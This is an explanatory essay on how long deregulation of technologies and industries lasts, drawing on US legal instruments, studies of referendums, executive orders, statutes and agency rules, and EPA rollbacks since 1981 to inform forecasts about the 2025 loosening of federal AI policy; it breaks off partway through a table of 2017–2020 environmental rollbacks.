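# Regulatory pendulum swings in past technology governance as a guide for AI

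## What counts as a deregulatory turn, and when is one temporary?

Governments regulate technologies and industries through statutes, agency rules, inspections and budgets, and they sometimes loosen what they had earlier tightened. In the United States people often call this pattern a pendulum. Brookings' *The pendulum is the pits*, written as Joe Biden prepared to take office, describes how Barack Obama's administration set about reversing George W. Bush's regulatory program, Donald Trump's set about reversing Obama's, and Biden's was about to do the same to Trump's. Some loosened rules do return, as the image suggests, but the deregulation of American airlines and trucking, which began in earnest under Jimmy Carter, is still in place more than four decades later. If a government loosens the rules on a technology, how likely are they to return, and how soon?

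These questions arise now because of artificial intelligence (AI). On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on the safe development of AI, one of 78 actions he cancelled in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later, in the executive order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

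### Turn, restoration and persistence

A deregulatory turn is a deliberate loosening of rules, enforcement or regulatory staffing in one field within a few years. A rule that becomes outdated because the technology changed does not count, since nobody chose to loosen it. An agency can make such a turn without changing any rules, for example by letting half its inspectors go.

Restoration is the return, by any instrument, of protection about as strong as what the government removed. If the new protection is clearly weaker, the restoration is partial. Persistence is the share of deregulatory turns, or of single policy choices, still in effect after a stated number of years. The number of years matters because "most deregulation lasts" could be true at five years and false at thirty.

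These terms are neutral. A deregulatory turn may last because the old rule did little good, and a restoration may bring back a rule that should have stayed repealed. The Brookings report argues that in early 2020 some laws meant to protect public health delayed innovations that might have improved the response to COVID-19, and that some of the emergency loosening may be worth making permanent.

People who say that the pendulum has swung back can mean that the old rule returned, that a different rule now gives similar protection, or only that politicians talk differently. Suppose a government abolishes a rule that an independent inspector must examine every ferry's hull once a year. Four years later a new transport minister promises in every speech to put passengers first, but changes nothing. In the sixth year a new law makes ports turn away ferries that lack sensors for hull damage, and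 the sensors catch about as many faults as the inspectors did. After ten years the government still has not brought back the annual inspection.

This turn lasted four years if measured by the speeches, six if measured by protection, and is still running if measured by the text of the old rule. The definition of restoration used here gives six years, because what passengers lost was protection against leaking hulls. Measuring protection takes more work than the other two methods, because someone has to find out how many faults the sensors catch. Checking whether the old text is back is much easier, but a count that relies on it will make deregulation look more durable than it was.

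### The ladder of instruments

How hard a deregulatory turn is to undo depends heavily on the legal instrument the government used. Before Trump first took office, *What Can President Trump "Undo"?*, a digest from the Federation of American Scientists, noted that a successor could revoke Obama's executive orders at once, while policies in other legal forms would take longer to undo. The same applies to policies that loosen regulation. The examples below come from American law, starting with the instruments that are easiest to reverse.

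A voluntary agreement is a promise that companies make to a government or to one another. Either side can usually drop or resume it without a vote or a hearing.

Enforcement practice is nearly as easy to change, because an agency can leave a rule on the books and stop bringing cases under it. Deacon (2010), in *Deregulation Through Nonenforcement*, drew on the George W. Bush years to argue that this is attractive because American courts presume they may not review a refusal to prosecute, and because the policy stays out of public view. According to the law review article *Accountability for Nonenforcement*, the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in Heckler v. Chaney protects even large shifts in enforcement from judicial review, unless the agency adopts a forward-looking program of sparing a whole category. The next administration can resume enforcement just as quietly if the agency still has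 the staff.

Budgets come next, though their place is debatable. Congress can loosen a rule by forbidding an agency to spend money on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Influence on Rulemaking and Regulation Through Appropriations Restrictions* sorted such bans in the spending act for 2008 into four kinds. Some stopped an agency from finishing a particular proposed rule, some kept it from regulating a whole area, some blocked it from carrying out or enforcing a rule, and some held only until someone took a stated step. A ban requires an act of Congress, but annual spending acts generally cover one fiscal year, so it lapses unless Congress renews it. Congress often does, and some bans appeared in all nine of the earlier years that the researchers checked. Because renewals can keep a one-year ban in force for a decade, legal form alone is a poor guide to how long a policy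 will last.

Any president can revoke a predecessor's executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes a policy on workplace notices that was reversed three times. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that no law required them to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's in February 2001, and Obama reversed Bush's in January 2009. Each reversal came within weeks of a change of party in the White House, and the Clinton and George W. Bush policies each lasted about eight years. An order can also fail to achieve its aim. Obama ordered the Guantánamo Bay detention facility closed in his first week in office, but it was still open in 2024.

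A final agency rule takes much longer to undo, because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 counts repeal as a form of rulemaking. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) explains that an agency must generally use the same notice-and-comment procedure to repeal or change a rule as to make one. The agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments from the public, issues a final text that responds to the significant ones, and normally waits at least 30 days before the text takes effect. Unfinished rules are easier to stop. The Congressional Research Service's *Can a New Administration Undo a Previous Administration's Regulations?* records that Reagan, Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama all moved to freeze their predecessors' pending rules within days of taking office.

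Opponents can then sue. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, courts must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or that skipped a required procedure. According to Bowers and Sheffner, an agency repealing a rule must acknowledge that it is changing course, show that the statute permits the new policy and give good reasons, though it need not prove the new policy better than the old. It must explain itself more fully if it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact, and it must weigh the interests of people who relied on the old rule. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the highway safety agency's withdrawal of a requirement for passive restraints in cars because the agency had not dealt with the benefits of airbags or with its earlier finding that such restraints saved lives. An agency that later wants to restore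 a repealed rule faces the same tests, and must explain any departure from the findings behind the repeal.

Agencies have recently found ways to shorten this process. The law lets them skip advance public comment for "good cause", which courts have read as essentially an emergency exception. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes its use for ordinary deregulation. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) delayed deadlines in its methane standards for oil and gas producers through an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. Environmental groups sued. The agency issued a final version in December, and the court dismissed the case against the interim rule as moot without deciding whether the shortcut had been lawful, so the industry got its delay anyway. But that same month,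 a federal court in Massachusetts rejected a halt on wind-energy permits that agencies had justified by citing the president's instruction. If judges allow these shortcuts, a later administration can try using them to tighten regulation.

Statutes are the hardest to undo because repealing one takes a new law. That law needs both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto, and most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. The Brookings report notes that the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 followed nearly a decade of proposals, and that the banking law of 1999 followed a campaign that began in the 1980s. It treats legislation as the way to achieve lasting regulation, and executive action as easily reversed. That is plausible, but the report supports it with a handful of cases rather than a systematic count.

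People who want to restore a protection can use a different instrument from the one that removed it. A state may legislate where a federal agency has withdrawn, much as the ports did in the ferry example. But the options vary considerably between rollbacks. *How to Undo the Trump Era Regulatory Rollbacks to Redo Environmental Protection* (2024), a guide from Harvard's environmental law program (EELP), predicted that a new administration would undo some rollbacks quickly and find others difficult or impossible to undo, depending partly on how the courts had ruled in the meantime.

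### The Congressional Review Act

The U.S. Congressional Review Act of 1996 is an exception to this order because it lets Congress cancel an agency rule without the 60 Senate votes that ordinary legislation tends to need. Agencies must send each new rule to Congress. For 60 days of session after that, the Senate can pass a resolution of disapproval by simple majority, with no amendments and at most ten hours of debate. The president must then sign it, unless Congress overrides a veto.

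Presidents seldom want to cancel their own agencies' rules, so the Congressional Review Act matters most after the White House changes party. If a rule reaches Congress in the last 60 days of a session, the review period restarts in the next session, which lets a new Congress strike down the previous administration's late rules. *The Congressional Review Act in 2025* (Hart-Curran, 2026) counts one use before 2017, 16 in 2017, three in 2021 and 22 in 2025. In some of the 2025 uses, Congress struck down three waivers that had let California set its own vehicle standards, although its own auditors had advised that the waivers were not rules. *Presidential Transitions* (Davis Noll and Revesz) groups the Act with suspensions of final rules and requests that courts pause pending cases, all once obscure tools that the first Trump administration used aggressively.

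Disapproval goes further than repeal because the law treats the rule as though it had never taken effect, and the agency may not reissue it "in substantially the same form" unless a later statute specifically authorizes that. Restoring the old rule word for word therefore requires a new act of Congress, though restoring similar protection might not require one.

The Congressional Review Act does not specify how different a new rule must be from the one Congress disapproved. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review Act Issues for the 117th Congress* found two rules that agencies had reissued after disapproval, one from the Labor Department in 2019 and one from the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021. The Labor Department's new rule on drug testing people who claim unemployment benefits gave states more freedom over when to test, and Congress did not overturn it.

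A court first interpreted the phrase in August 2025, in a case Hart-Curran describes. In 2017 Congress had disapproved a broad privacy order from the Federal Communications Commission that included a section on reporting data breaches. In 2024 the commission issued an order on breach reporting alone. The majority compared the two orders as a whole and found them different enough. The dissenting judge compared only the breach-reporting rules, found only technical changes, and warned that agencies could now evade the Act with small edits. As of February 2026 the commission had obtained a pause in the case while it reviewed the 2024 order, so the ruling might not survive.

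The bar also applies when Congress disapproves a rule that loosened earlier standards, so the agency cannot loosen them again in substantially the same way.

### Base rates, reference classes and hazard rates

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. If 8 of 20 hypothetical deregulatory turns ended in restoration within ten years, the base rate of restoration at ten years is 40%, and the base rate of persistence is 60%.

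A reference class is the set of cases that a forecaster treats as comparable, and the forecast can depend on it more than on anything else. Suppose that ten of the 20 deregulatory turns were executive orders and ten were statutes, and that regulation was restored after seven of the orders and one of the statutes. The estimated probability of restoration would then be 70% for a new executive order and 10% for a new statute. Narrower classes resemble the new case more closely but contain fewer cases, and in a class of ten, a single case changes the rate by ten percentage points. No formula determines which class to use, so it helps to try several reasonable ones and see how much the estimates differ.

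A ten-year base rate does not show when turns end within the decade. That requires the hazard rate, which is the chance that a turn still in place ends during the next period. With a hazard of 5% a year, 95 of 100 turns survive the first year and about 90 survive the second (0.95 × 0.95). About 60 survive the tenth (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), which matches the 60% above.

Political hazards are rarely so steady, as the workplace notice showed with its long quiet stretches and sudden reversals. If the hazard were 1% in each of three ordinary years and 16% in the year after the presidency changes party, about 81 of 100 turns would remain after four years, almost the same as with a steady 5% hazard. But someone deciding when to have a draft law ready would plan very differently in the two cases.

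### Unfinished observations

Recent turns complicate any such count because they have not had time to end. Statisticians call them right-censored, meaning that observation stopped before the outcome was known.

Suppose there are ten deregulatory turns. Four began two years ago and all still stand. The other six began at least ten years ago; one ended in its first year, two ended in their fifth, and three lasted the full ten years. Seven of the ten are in place today, but four of those seven are only two years old, so the 70% figure is weak evidence of how many turns last ten years. Excluding the four recent turns gives three in six, or 50%, but ignores the evidence that all four lasted two years.

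The usual remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, counts each turn only for the years it has been observed. In the first year, all ten turns were under observation and one ended, so 90% survived. By the fifth year, only five older turns were still under observation, because the other four were too recent. Two of the five ended, so 60% survived. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.6 gives an estimate that 54% of turns last ten years. The method assumes that recent turns will end at the same rate as older ones, which is doubtful if politics has changed.

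In December 2026, the federal deregulatory turn on AI was not quite two years old, so it was too early to count any parts still in force as lasting.

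## How often are laws, rules and executive orders undone?

Older policies have had time to end, and several researchers have counted how many did. Most of the laws, orders and rules they counted had nothing to do with deregulation, so the figures don't directly measure how long a deregulatory turn lasts. They do give a rough idea of how durable each type of policy has been and how often people who lose a policy fight win it later.

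### Close referendums

The longest record comes from American state referendums. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), traced more than 800 state policies that voters narrowly passed or rejected since 1900. Each vote was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, usually 50%.

Freitas-Groff used close votes because counting how many laws survive can overstate how much the original votes mattered. Suppose that 80 of 100 laws that voters approved in 1920 are still in force. If most of them won by landslides, the same states would probably have adopted them within a few years anyway, so the 1920 votes changed little. But a measure with 50.5% support is about as popular as one with 49.5%, and bad weather on polling day could have reversed their results. If outcomes for narrow winners and narrow losers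 still differ decades later, the vote itself is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design because they look for a sudden jump in later outcomes where support crosses the threshold.

After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, as were just under 40% of those that barely failed. The gap between the two groups had shrunk from 100 percentage points to about 40. Most of that change, nearly 40 points, came from failed policies that were adopted later. Repeal of policies that had passed accounted for roughly 20 points.

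Most of the late adoptions came in the first few years or decades, and then the lines levelled off. Freitas-Groff put the half-life of the effect at about 50 years but warned against projecting that forward, because the hazard was much lower in the later years. If the effect kept shrinking at its average rate over the first century, 16% of it would remain after 200 years (0.4 × 0.4), but Freitas-Groff expected significantly more to remain. The 100-year figure can only come from votes held before the mid-1920s, when state politics was very different. But the effect was also above 40 points at 20 and 40 years, and many more votes are old enough to be included in those figures.

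The policies that lasted do not seem to have been too trivial to fight over. Freitas-Groff rated each measure's impact on a five-point scale and used official forecasts of its effect on state finances, and neither predicted persistence. Excluding policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger, since states often repeal such laws. The results were also similar across subjects and across measures from the left and the right.

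The best-fitting explanation is declining salience, meaning that people stop paying attention. A measure tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then falls back to normal, and the voters' decision stays in place because hardly anyone is working to change it. Freitas-Groff found no sign that voters changed their minds after a policy took effect, or that policies generated their own support over time. Measures that directly affected more people, or that drew more news coverage before the campaign, persisted somewhat less, which fits the explanation because interest in them was less likely to fade.

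Persistence was also weaker where politicians could negotiate over the size of a policy, as they can with a tax but not with the death penalty. In a smaller set of cases from Congress, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form, and taxes showed a similar pattern. Freitas-Groff guessed that federal regulations would behave roughly like the referendums, except that the losing side would be more likely to eventually get a weaker version of what it wanted.

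The study also contains too few votes on any one subject to show whether pollution control, for example, follows a different pattern. It counts a policy as present if some version of it is in force, but it could still miss a looser substitute. Freitas-Groff thought such cases were rare. Most policies are not decided by a near-tie, and in a simulation of measures with more than 55% support, the effect of passage after 100 years was about a quarter smaller, because popular measures that fail are more likely to pass later.

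Local votes show in more detail how often the losing side tries again. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) examines 1,640 referendums on preserving open land that 1,031 American municipalities held between 1988 and 2012. It uses the same design over a much shorter period. Within five years, places where a measure had barely failed held 0.47 more such referendums than places where one had barely passed, and approved 0.28 more. The researchers interpret this to mean that nearly half of the narrow losers tried again and more than a quarter succeeded.

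That reading goes slightly beyond the numbers, which are differences between two groups and could partly reflect winners who felt no need for another vote. The data also cannot show whether the second measure concerned the same piece of land. Still, the result is consistent with the state figures. If about a quarter of narrow defeats turn into victories within five years and just under 40% within a century, most of those victories come in the first five years.

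On average, funding in municipalities that first voted no also never caught up with funding in those that voted yes. When municipalities whose measures had failed tried again, they tended to cut the amount requested per resident by about 40% relative to those whose measures had passed, although this difference faded among close votes. Support usually rose on the second attempt. Where the first measure had lost by less than ten points, the margin improved by almost 11 points. Gill and colleagues thought this might reflect growing familiarity or a return to the usual level of support.

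### Executive orders

Most executive orders survive, even though any later president can cancel them. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) used survival analysis to study the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. The results supported a theory that how long an order lasts depends partly on fixed features of the order and partly on the changing political climate.

Two political scientists later extended these data to January 2021, covering nearly 6,500 orders. Presidents had never formally revoked 74% of them. To focus on political reversals, they also counted revocations in the next full presidential term, excluding ceremonial orders such as service awards and holiday closings. Presidents revoked about 11% of orders within that term. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. It was about 3 points higher if one party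 held both the White House and Congress when the order was issued, perhaps because a president facing a hostile Congress writes more moderate orders.

The extension's main idea is outcome immutability, the idea that some orders have effects that a later order cannot reverse. The researchers put an order in this group if it gave up something the government could not recover (by selling land or releasing secrets, for example), physically moved or altered property, or assigned property or staff to a particular purpose. About 41% of orders qualified. Presidents eventually revoked 21% of these, compared with 30% of the rest.

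An executive order can have lasting effects even after it is revoked. In 2015 Barack Obama ordered local police forces to return tracked armored vehicles, grenade launchers and some other military equipment, and they did so within six months. The Defense Department scrapped much of the equipment because storing it was costly, and in Michigan the National Guard blew up the old vehicles in target practice. Donald Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the number of weapons in circulation did not rise. In a count of revocations, the policy would appear to have lasted two years, although much of its effect was permanent.

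The classification is fairly crude. Software sorted 63% of the orders by searching for key phrases, without anyone reading them, and the researchers assumed that agencies had carried out what each order said. An order might also outlast a successor who opposes it for reasons other than immutability. *Persistent Unilateral Action* points to policy feedback, in which a policy strengthens the groups that later defend it.

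These averages are a poor guide to any order the public has heard of. Most executive orders deal with matters such as pay scales, advisory commissions and the use of a particular tract of land, and a new president has little reason to look at them. If one order in ten were a partisan symbol, and presidents eventually revoked 80% of those but only 20% of the rest, the overall revocation rate would be 26% (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20%), which matches the real figure. An overall survival rate of 74% is therefore compatible with only 20% of the orders people argue about surviving.

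Some directives are reversed whenever the presidency changes party. Ronald Reagan barred foreign aid money from going to overseas organizations that provide abortions. Bill Clinton lifted the ban, George W. Bush restored it, Barack Obama lifted it again, Donald Trump restored and expanded it, and Joe Biden removed it. The 4.5-point effect of a change in party covers both swings like this and hundreds of orders that neither party cares about.

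Orders with hard-to-reverse outcomes tended to score higher when other scholars rated the significance of 3,512 of these orders. But such orders have become rarer, falling from a majority of each year's orders until the early 1950s to about one in five since the Reagan years. Recent presidents have mostly used orders to start a policy process or change how agencies manage themselves, and a successor can stop either fairly easily. An average that goes back to 1937 therefore probably overstates how durable a modern order is.

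### Statutes

The political scientist Jordan Ragusa searched for later repeals of landmark laws that Congress passed from 1951 to 2006. LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* reports that the risk of repeal rises for about ten years (five Congresses) after enactment, then declines for the rest of a law's life. A law that survives its first change of government has therefore not yet reached its highest risk of repeal.

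This study counts a law as repealed if Congress repeals at least one of its provisions, a standard that is easy for a long law to meet. Ragusa applied the model to the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010, which he estimated to contain about 1,300 provisions. If Republicans won only the House of Representatives that autumn, the model put the chance of Congress repealing some part of the law in the following two years at 52%. If they controlled the whole government after 2012, the chance for the next Congress was 69%. Ragusa cautioned that these numbers were high because of the law's size. They are very little help in predicting whether the law as a whole would survive.

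Repeal looks rarer by a stricter count. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, catalogued 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, an average of 1.3 per Congress. No official list of repeals exists, so they worked from old newspapers and reference books. They don't give the number of major laws that Congress could have repealed, so the count can't be converted into a rate. Still, 89 repeals in 135 years is a small number for a legislature that passes new laws in every session.

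The repeals came in bursts. *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (Ragusa and Birkhead) reports that they were most frequent when the majority party was united and had just returned from a long time in the minority. These two conditions reinforced each other. When Republicans took both chambers in 1995 after decades almost always in the minority, the model implied that one standard deviation more unity would have roughly tripled the probability of repeal. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, extra unity made no difference. Congress also repealed tax laws more readily than most others, and it often repealed wartime laws soon after the war.

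Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* compares every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years. Bills to repeal a law were less likely to pass than new laws, amendments, spending bills or renewals of existing programs, even after adjusting for other features of the bills. Lawmakers can bargain over the clauses of a new law until they have a majority, but a straight repeal lets them choose only between the present law and whatever came before it. One party's control of the whole government only weakly predicted whether a repeal would pass.

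Even very prominent repeal campaigns tend to fail. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) used spikes in newspaper coverage to identify the major drives since 1900 to repeal a domestic measure, and found three. Opponents of Prohibition won in 1933, fourteen years after the states ratified it. Labor unions and their allies have never managed to remove the clause of the 1947 Taft–Hartley Act that lets states pass right-to-work laws, although Democratic platforms attacked the act in whole or in part nine times between 1948 and 1980. The Republican drive against the Affordable Care Act failed in 2017. Three cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the one success involved a constitutional amendment, but both failed campaigns had a major party's support for years.

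Counting repeals misses a lot of the ways laws are undone. After failing to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Republicans cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero, which removed the force of a central provision while leaving it on the books. Congress can also defund a program or let its authorization lapse, and a president can dismiss the people who run it. Because a statute can stay intact long after its program has shrunk to very little, it helps to track programs as well as statutes. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell did this in a 2010 study of federal programs, treating a program's survival as dependent on both the politics of the year it began and the politics that followed.

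### Agency rules

Courts can strike down a new rule long before a later administration repeals it. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes a dataset of 1,870 major rules (those with the largest economic effects) issued over about 24 years from 1996. Opponents challenged 397 of them, or 21%, in court. The share rose from just under 17% of the Clinton administration's major rules to just over 28% of those from Trump's first term.

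Agencies usually win when their actions are challenged in court, with an average win rate of 69% across eleven studies, according to Brookings' *Trump's deregulatory efforts keep losing in court*. The first Trump administration won only 23% of the time, with 57 wins and 188 losses after later reversals, according to the Institute for Policy Integrity's *Roundup* of litigation over agency actions from 2017 to 2021. The institute, part of New York University's law school, filed supporting briefs in several of the cases but represented none of the parties. Its count excludes suits over presidential orders that took effect without agency action.

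The Trump administration's win rate in court depended a good deal on which cases people included and when they counted, since court cases, like deregulatory turns, can still be unresolved at the time of a count. Brookings, looking only at deregulatory rules, had earlier found one win against 18 cases that the administration lost or abandoned. The ABA Journal's *Trump administration wins only 36% of time before GOP-appointed judges* gave a later interim figure of 17%, taken from work by the law professor Bethany Davis Noll. In January 2021 many environmental cases were still undecided, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump Environmental Record Marked by Big Losses, Undecided Cases* (2021) described the overall record as mixed and the exact win rate as disputed.

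The administration won only 36% of its cases before Republican appointees, whereas Reagan, Clinton and both Bushes won between 68% and 84% before judges appointed by their own party, so hostile judges cannot account for most of the losses. Haste does not seem to be a full explanation either. An analysis in Bloomberg Law found win rates of 24% in disputes over skipping public comment and 30% in disputes over the agency's authority under the statute. An agency that skipped public comment can go back and hold it, but if a court holds that the statute forbids the policy, the agency generally needs a new statute. Losing on authority therefore keeps the old rule in place for much longer.

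Most rules never reached a court, so a 77% loss rate does not mean that courts struck down most of what the administration did. If the institute's loss rate applied to the 28% of major rules that opponents challenged, courts would have stopped about 22% of all major rules (0.28 × 0.77). This estimate is rough because the institute also counted actions that were not major rules. Courts may well have stopped a larger share of the important deregulation, because opponents have the most reason to sue over the rules that matter most to them.

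The second Trump administration has also lost most of its early cases, though by a smaller margin. *In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals* (Bayles, 2026) reviewed more than 400 lawsuits against the administration and found that it lost nearly twice as often as it won, which implies a win rate of a little over a third. It did better when it appealed. The review covered more than agency rules, so its figure is not directly comparable with the 23%, and early defeats that the administration later overturns will drop out of the final tally.

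Even after the burst of cancellations in 2025, Congress has cancelled far fewer rules than the courts have. Hart-Curran counted 20 uses of the Congressional Review Act up to 2021. Even if all 20 cancelled rules had been major, they would make up only about 1% of the major rules issued since 1996. The risk is much higher than 1% for rules issued in an outgoing president's last months, and close to zero for most others. In 2021 Congress used the act against only three rules, whereas the outgoing administration had lost in court 188 times, by the institute's count.

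### When the policy is a repeal

The durability of policy, which people often cite as a reason to expect protections to survive, may also make their abolition last. Abolishing a protection is a policy choice too, and the referendum results contain no evidence that such choices are shorter-lived than others.

Suppose 200 states have the same workplace inspection law and vote on whether to abolish it. The repeal barely passes in 100 states and barely fails in the other 100. If these measures behave like the ones in Freitas-Groff's data, then a century later about 80 of the states that passed the repeal would still have no inspections, and about 20 would have brought them back. Of the states that rejected it, about 60 would still have inspections and about 40 would have abolished them later. Narrowly passing the repeal would therefore cut a state's chance of having inspections a century later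 from about 60% to about 20%.

In the referendum data, the two groups of states are still about 40 points apart after 100 years. If policy swung like a pendulum, they would end up looking alike, because each would keep moving back and forth whatever happened in the first vote. Declining public attention would explain why repeals last as easily as why new laws do. Once the inspectors have gone and the argument has died down, someone has to put the question on the agenda again to bring them back, and most of the people who could do so have moved on to other things.

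The 20% figure is too pessimistic as a forecast of restoration, for two reasons. First, as in the ferry example, a legislature could restore the protection by another route, such as making employers pay much more for injuries. Second, regulation is easy to scale up or down, so some of the 80 states might bring back inspections for only the most dangerous workplaces. Freitas-Groff's evidence on taxes and on failed bills in Congress suggests that this kind of partial restoration is the most likely.

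## What became of rollbacks in environmental regulation?

American politicians have made four serious attempts since 1980 to loosen environmental regulation. Three began long enough ago that we can see what followed. Together, those three used most of the instruments described earlier, from leaving rules unenforced to passing acts of Congress.

### The EPA under Anne Gorsuch

In 1981 Ronald Reagan chose Anne Gorsuch, a conservative Colorado state legislator, to run the EPA. She left the statutes unchanged and worked through budgets and enforcement. According to Marketplace (2017), the budget was cut by a quarter and enforcement cases plummeted. GAO's *Impact of Budget Reductions on EPA Programs* (1982), a review by Congress's auditors, examined 43 cases that the EPA had sent to the Justice Department and then withdrawn. The EPA told the auditors that it was streamlining its referrals.

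Bunk's *How Reagan's EPA Chief Paved the Way for Trump's Assault* says the workforce shrank by 20%. The EPA's own table of staff and budgets shows a slightly smaller fall of 17%, from 13,078 in fiscal 1980 to 10,832 in fiscal 1983. The total budget in that table rose between 1981 and 1983, but it includes large grants for building sewage plants, so the budget cut of a quarter presumably refers to the agency's operating budget. Congress had also recently given the agency more to do, as High Country News points out. One new job was Superfund, a program set up in 1980 to clean up abandoned hazardous waste sites.

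The agency also considered letting refiners put more lead in gasoline. Lead was a cheap way to raise octane, but it poisoned people who breathed the exhaust, especially children. The existing limit for large refineries was an average of 0.5 grams of lead per gallon across all the gasoline they made, and small refineries had until October 1982 to meet it. In February 1982 the agency asked whether it should relax the limits for every refiner or only for small ones, according to Whittemore's summary of *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA*. That spring, close to 100 people testified on the proposal, according to the headline of a Science News article, *Close to 100 Testify on EPA Proposal to Increase Gasoline Lead* (1982).

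In October the agency tightened the rule instead. It limited lead to 1.10 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline, with a temporary limit of 1.90 for small refiners. The old limit of 0.5 grams was lower, but it applied to the average across all of a refinery's gasoline, including unleaded. If 70% of a refinery's output was unleaded, the other 30% could contain about 1.67 grams per gallon (0.5 ÷ 0.3). Under the new rule leaded gasoline could average at most 1.10 grams however much unleaded the refinery sold, so total lead would fall as drivers replaced their old cars.

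Small refiners sued. The court upheld the 1.10-gram limit for them and threw out the looser temporary one, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1983). In 1985 the EPA cut the limit to 0.10 grams. According to EPA's *Prohibition on Gasoline Containing Lead or Lead Additives*, refiners were using less than 1% as much lead by 1988 as in the peak year of 1970, and the phase-out ended in January 1996. Gorsuch was still in office when the agency changed course in 1982, so a new administration can't explain the reversal. The evidence of harm submitted during the comment period is a more likely explanation.

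Gorsuch lost her job over Superfund. House committees suspected the agency of going easy on polluters and timing cleanups for political advantage, and subpoenaed its files. She withheld some of them on Reagan's instructions, and the House held her in contempt in December 1982. Time reported that the agency told one congressman that the subpoenaed appointment calendars of Rita Lavelle, who ran Superfund, had "disappeared" while staff were preparing a memo to explain erasures in them. Gorsuch resigned on March 9, 1983. Employees celebrated with eight cases of champagne when the agency's top lawyer resigned a few weeks later.

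Reagan brought back William Ruckelshaus, the EPA's first administrator, and staffing began to grow again the next year. Congress meanwhile took away some of the discretion Gorsuch had used. Its 1984 hazardous waste law set deadlines for the agency to decide which wastes companies could safely bury. If the agency missed a deadline, burial was banned automatically, so industry could no longer gain from the agency's inaction. In 1986 Congress renewed Superfund with $8.5 billion, more than five times the original sum, and required factories to report their toxic releases to the public. *Environmental policy and equity prices* notes that the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 passed with overwhelming majorities from both parties. Republican presidents signed all three laws. The link to Gorsuch is clearest for the 1984 and 1986 laws, since by 1990 acid rain and a new president probably mattered more.

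Staffing took longer to recover than the rules did. In 1985, four years after Gorsuch arrived, the agency had 5% fewer staff than in 1980, although the lead limit and the hazardous waste law were both already stricter. Staffing passed the 1980 level only in 1987, four years after she left, and by then the agency had several more laws to carry out. Ten years after her arrival, it had 26% more staff than in 1980. After twenty years, leaded gasoline was gone from American roads and the stricter statutes were still in force.

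### The budget riders of 1995

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, and in 1995 they tried to weaken the EPA through its annual spending bill. The House version would have cut the agency's budget by about a third. It also carried 17 riders that barred the agency from spending money on tasks such as protecting wetlands or controlling toxic emissions from oil refineries. In late July, some moderate Republicans joined Democrats in a narrow House vote to remove the riders, but a tied vote three days later restored them. Bill Clinton vetoed the bill in December, and the spending law that passed in April 1996 left out most of the riders.

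The damage to the agency was small and brief. Its budget fell by 10% and its staff by 2% in fiscal 1996, but both were above their 1995 levels by 1998.

In July and August 1996, the same Congress passed two environmental laws by huge margins, and each gave something to both sides. Manufacturers had long opposed a ban on any trace of cancer-causing pesticides in processed food, and the pesticide law dropped it. In exchange, the law set one health standard for all food and generally required an extra margin of safety for children. The drinking water law let the agency weigh costs when it set limits and no longer required it to regulate 25 new contaminants every three years. It also created a fund for repairing water systems and required utilities to send customers a yearly report on what was in their water.

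Other deregulation by that Congress lasted longer. A budget rider barred the Transportation Department from tightening fuel economy standards, and Congress renewed the ban every year until 2001. The Congressional Review Act, passed in March 1996, is still in use. The fuel economy ban attracted far less attention than the fight over the EPA, which fits the evidence from referendums that policies last when people stop paying attention to them.

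The 1995 attack on the EPA mostly failed before it took effect, so counting it as a deregulatory turn that ended within a year would make deregulation look more fragile than it is. The agency's staff reached 18,110 in 1999, the most in its history, and in 2005 was still about as large as in 1995. By 2015 it was 16% smaller, after a slow decline under presidents of both parties that caused far less uproar than the 1995 attack.

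### The rollbacks of 2017 to 2020

The first Trump administration did most of its environmental deregulation by rewriting agency rules. By January 2021, the *New York Times* had counted nearly 100 completed rollbacks and more than a dozen unfinished ones. *Resilience of environmental policy amidst the rise of conservative populism* describes several rollbacks made by other means, including executive orders and an act of Congress on mining waste. The table tracks eight prominent rollbacks through the end of 2024.

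| What the government loosened | Instrument | Position at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Flood standards for federally funded building | Executive order, 2017 | Restored by executive order, 2021 |
| Protections for the northern Bering Sea | Executive order, 2017 | Restored by executive order, 2021 |
| Limits on coal-mining debris in streams | Congressional Review Act, 2017 | Not restored |
| Carbon limits for existing power plants | Agency rule, 2019 | New rule in 2024, with no cuts due before 2030 |
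| Federal protection of wetlands and small streams | Agency rules, 2019 and 2020 | Partly restored; a court struck down the 2020 rule, but the Supreme Court then narrowed the law |
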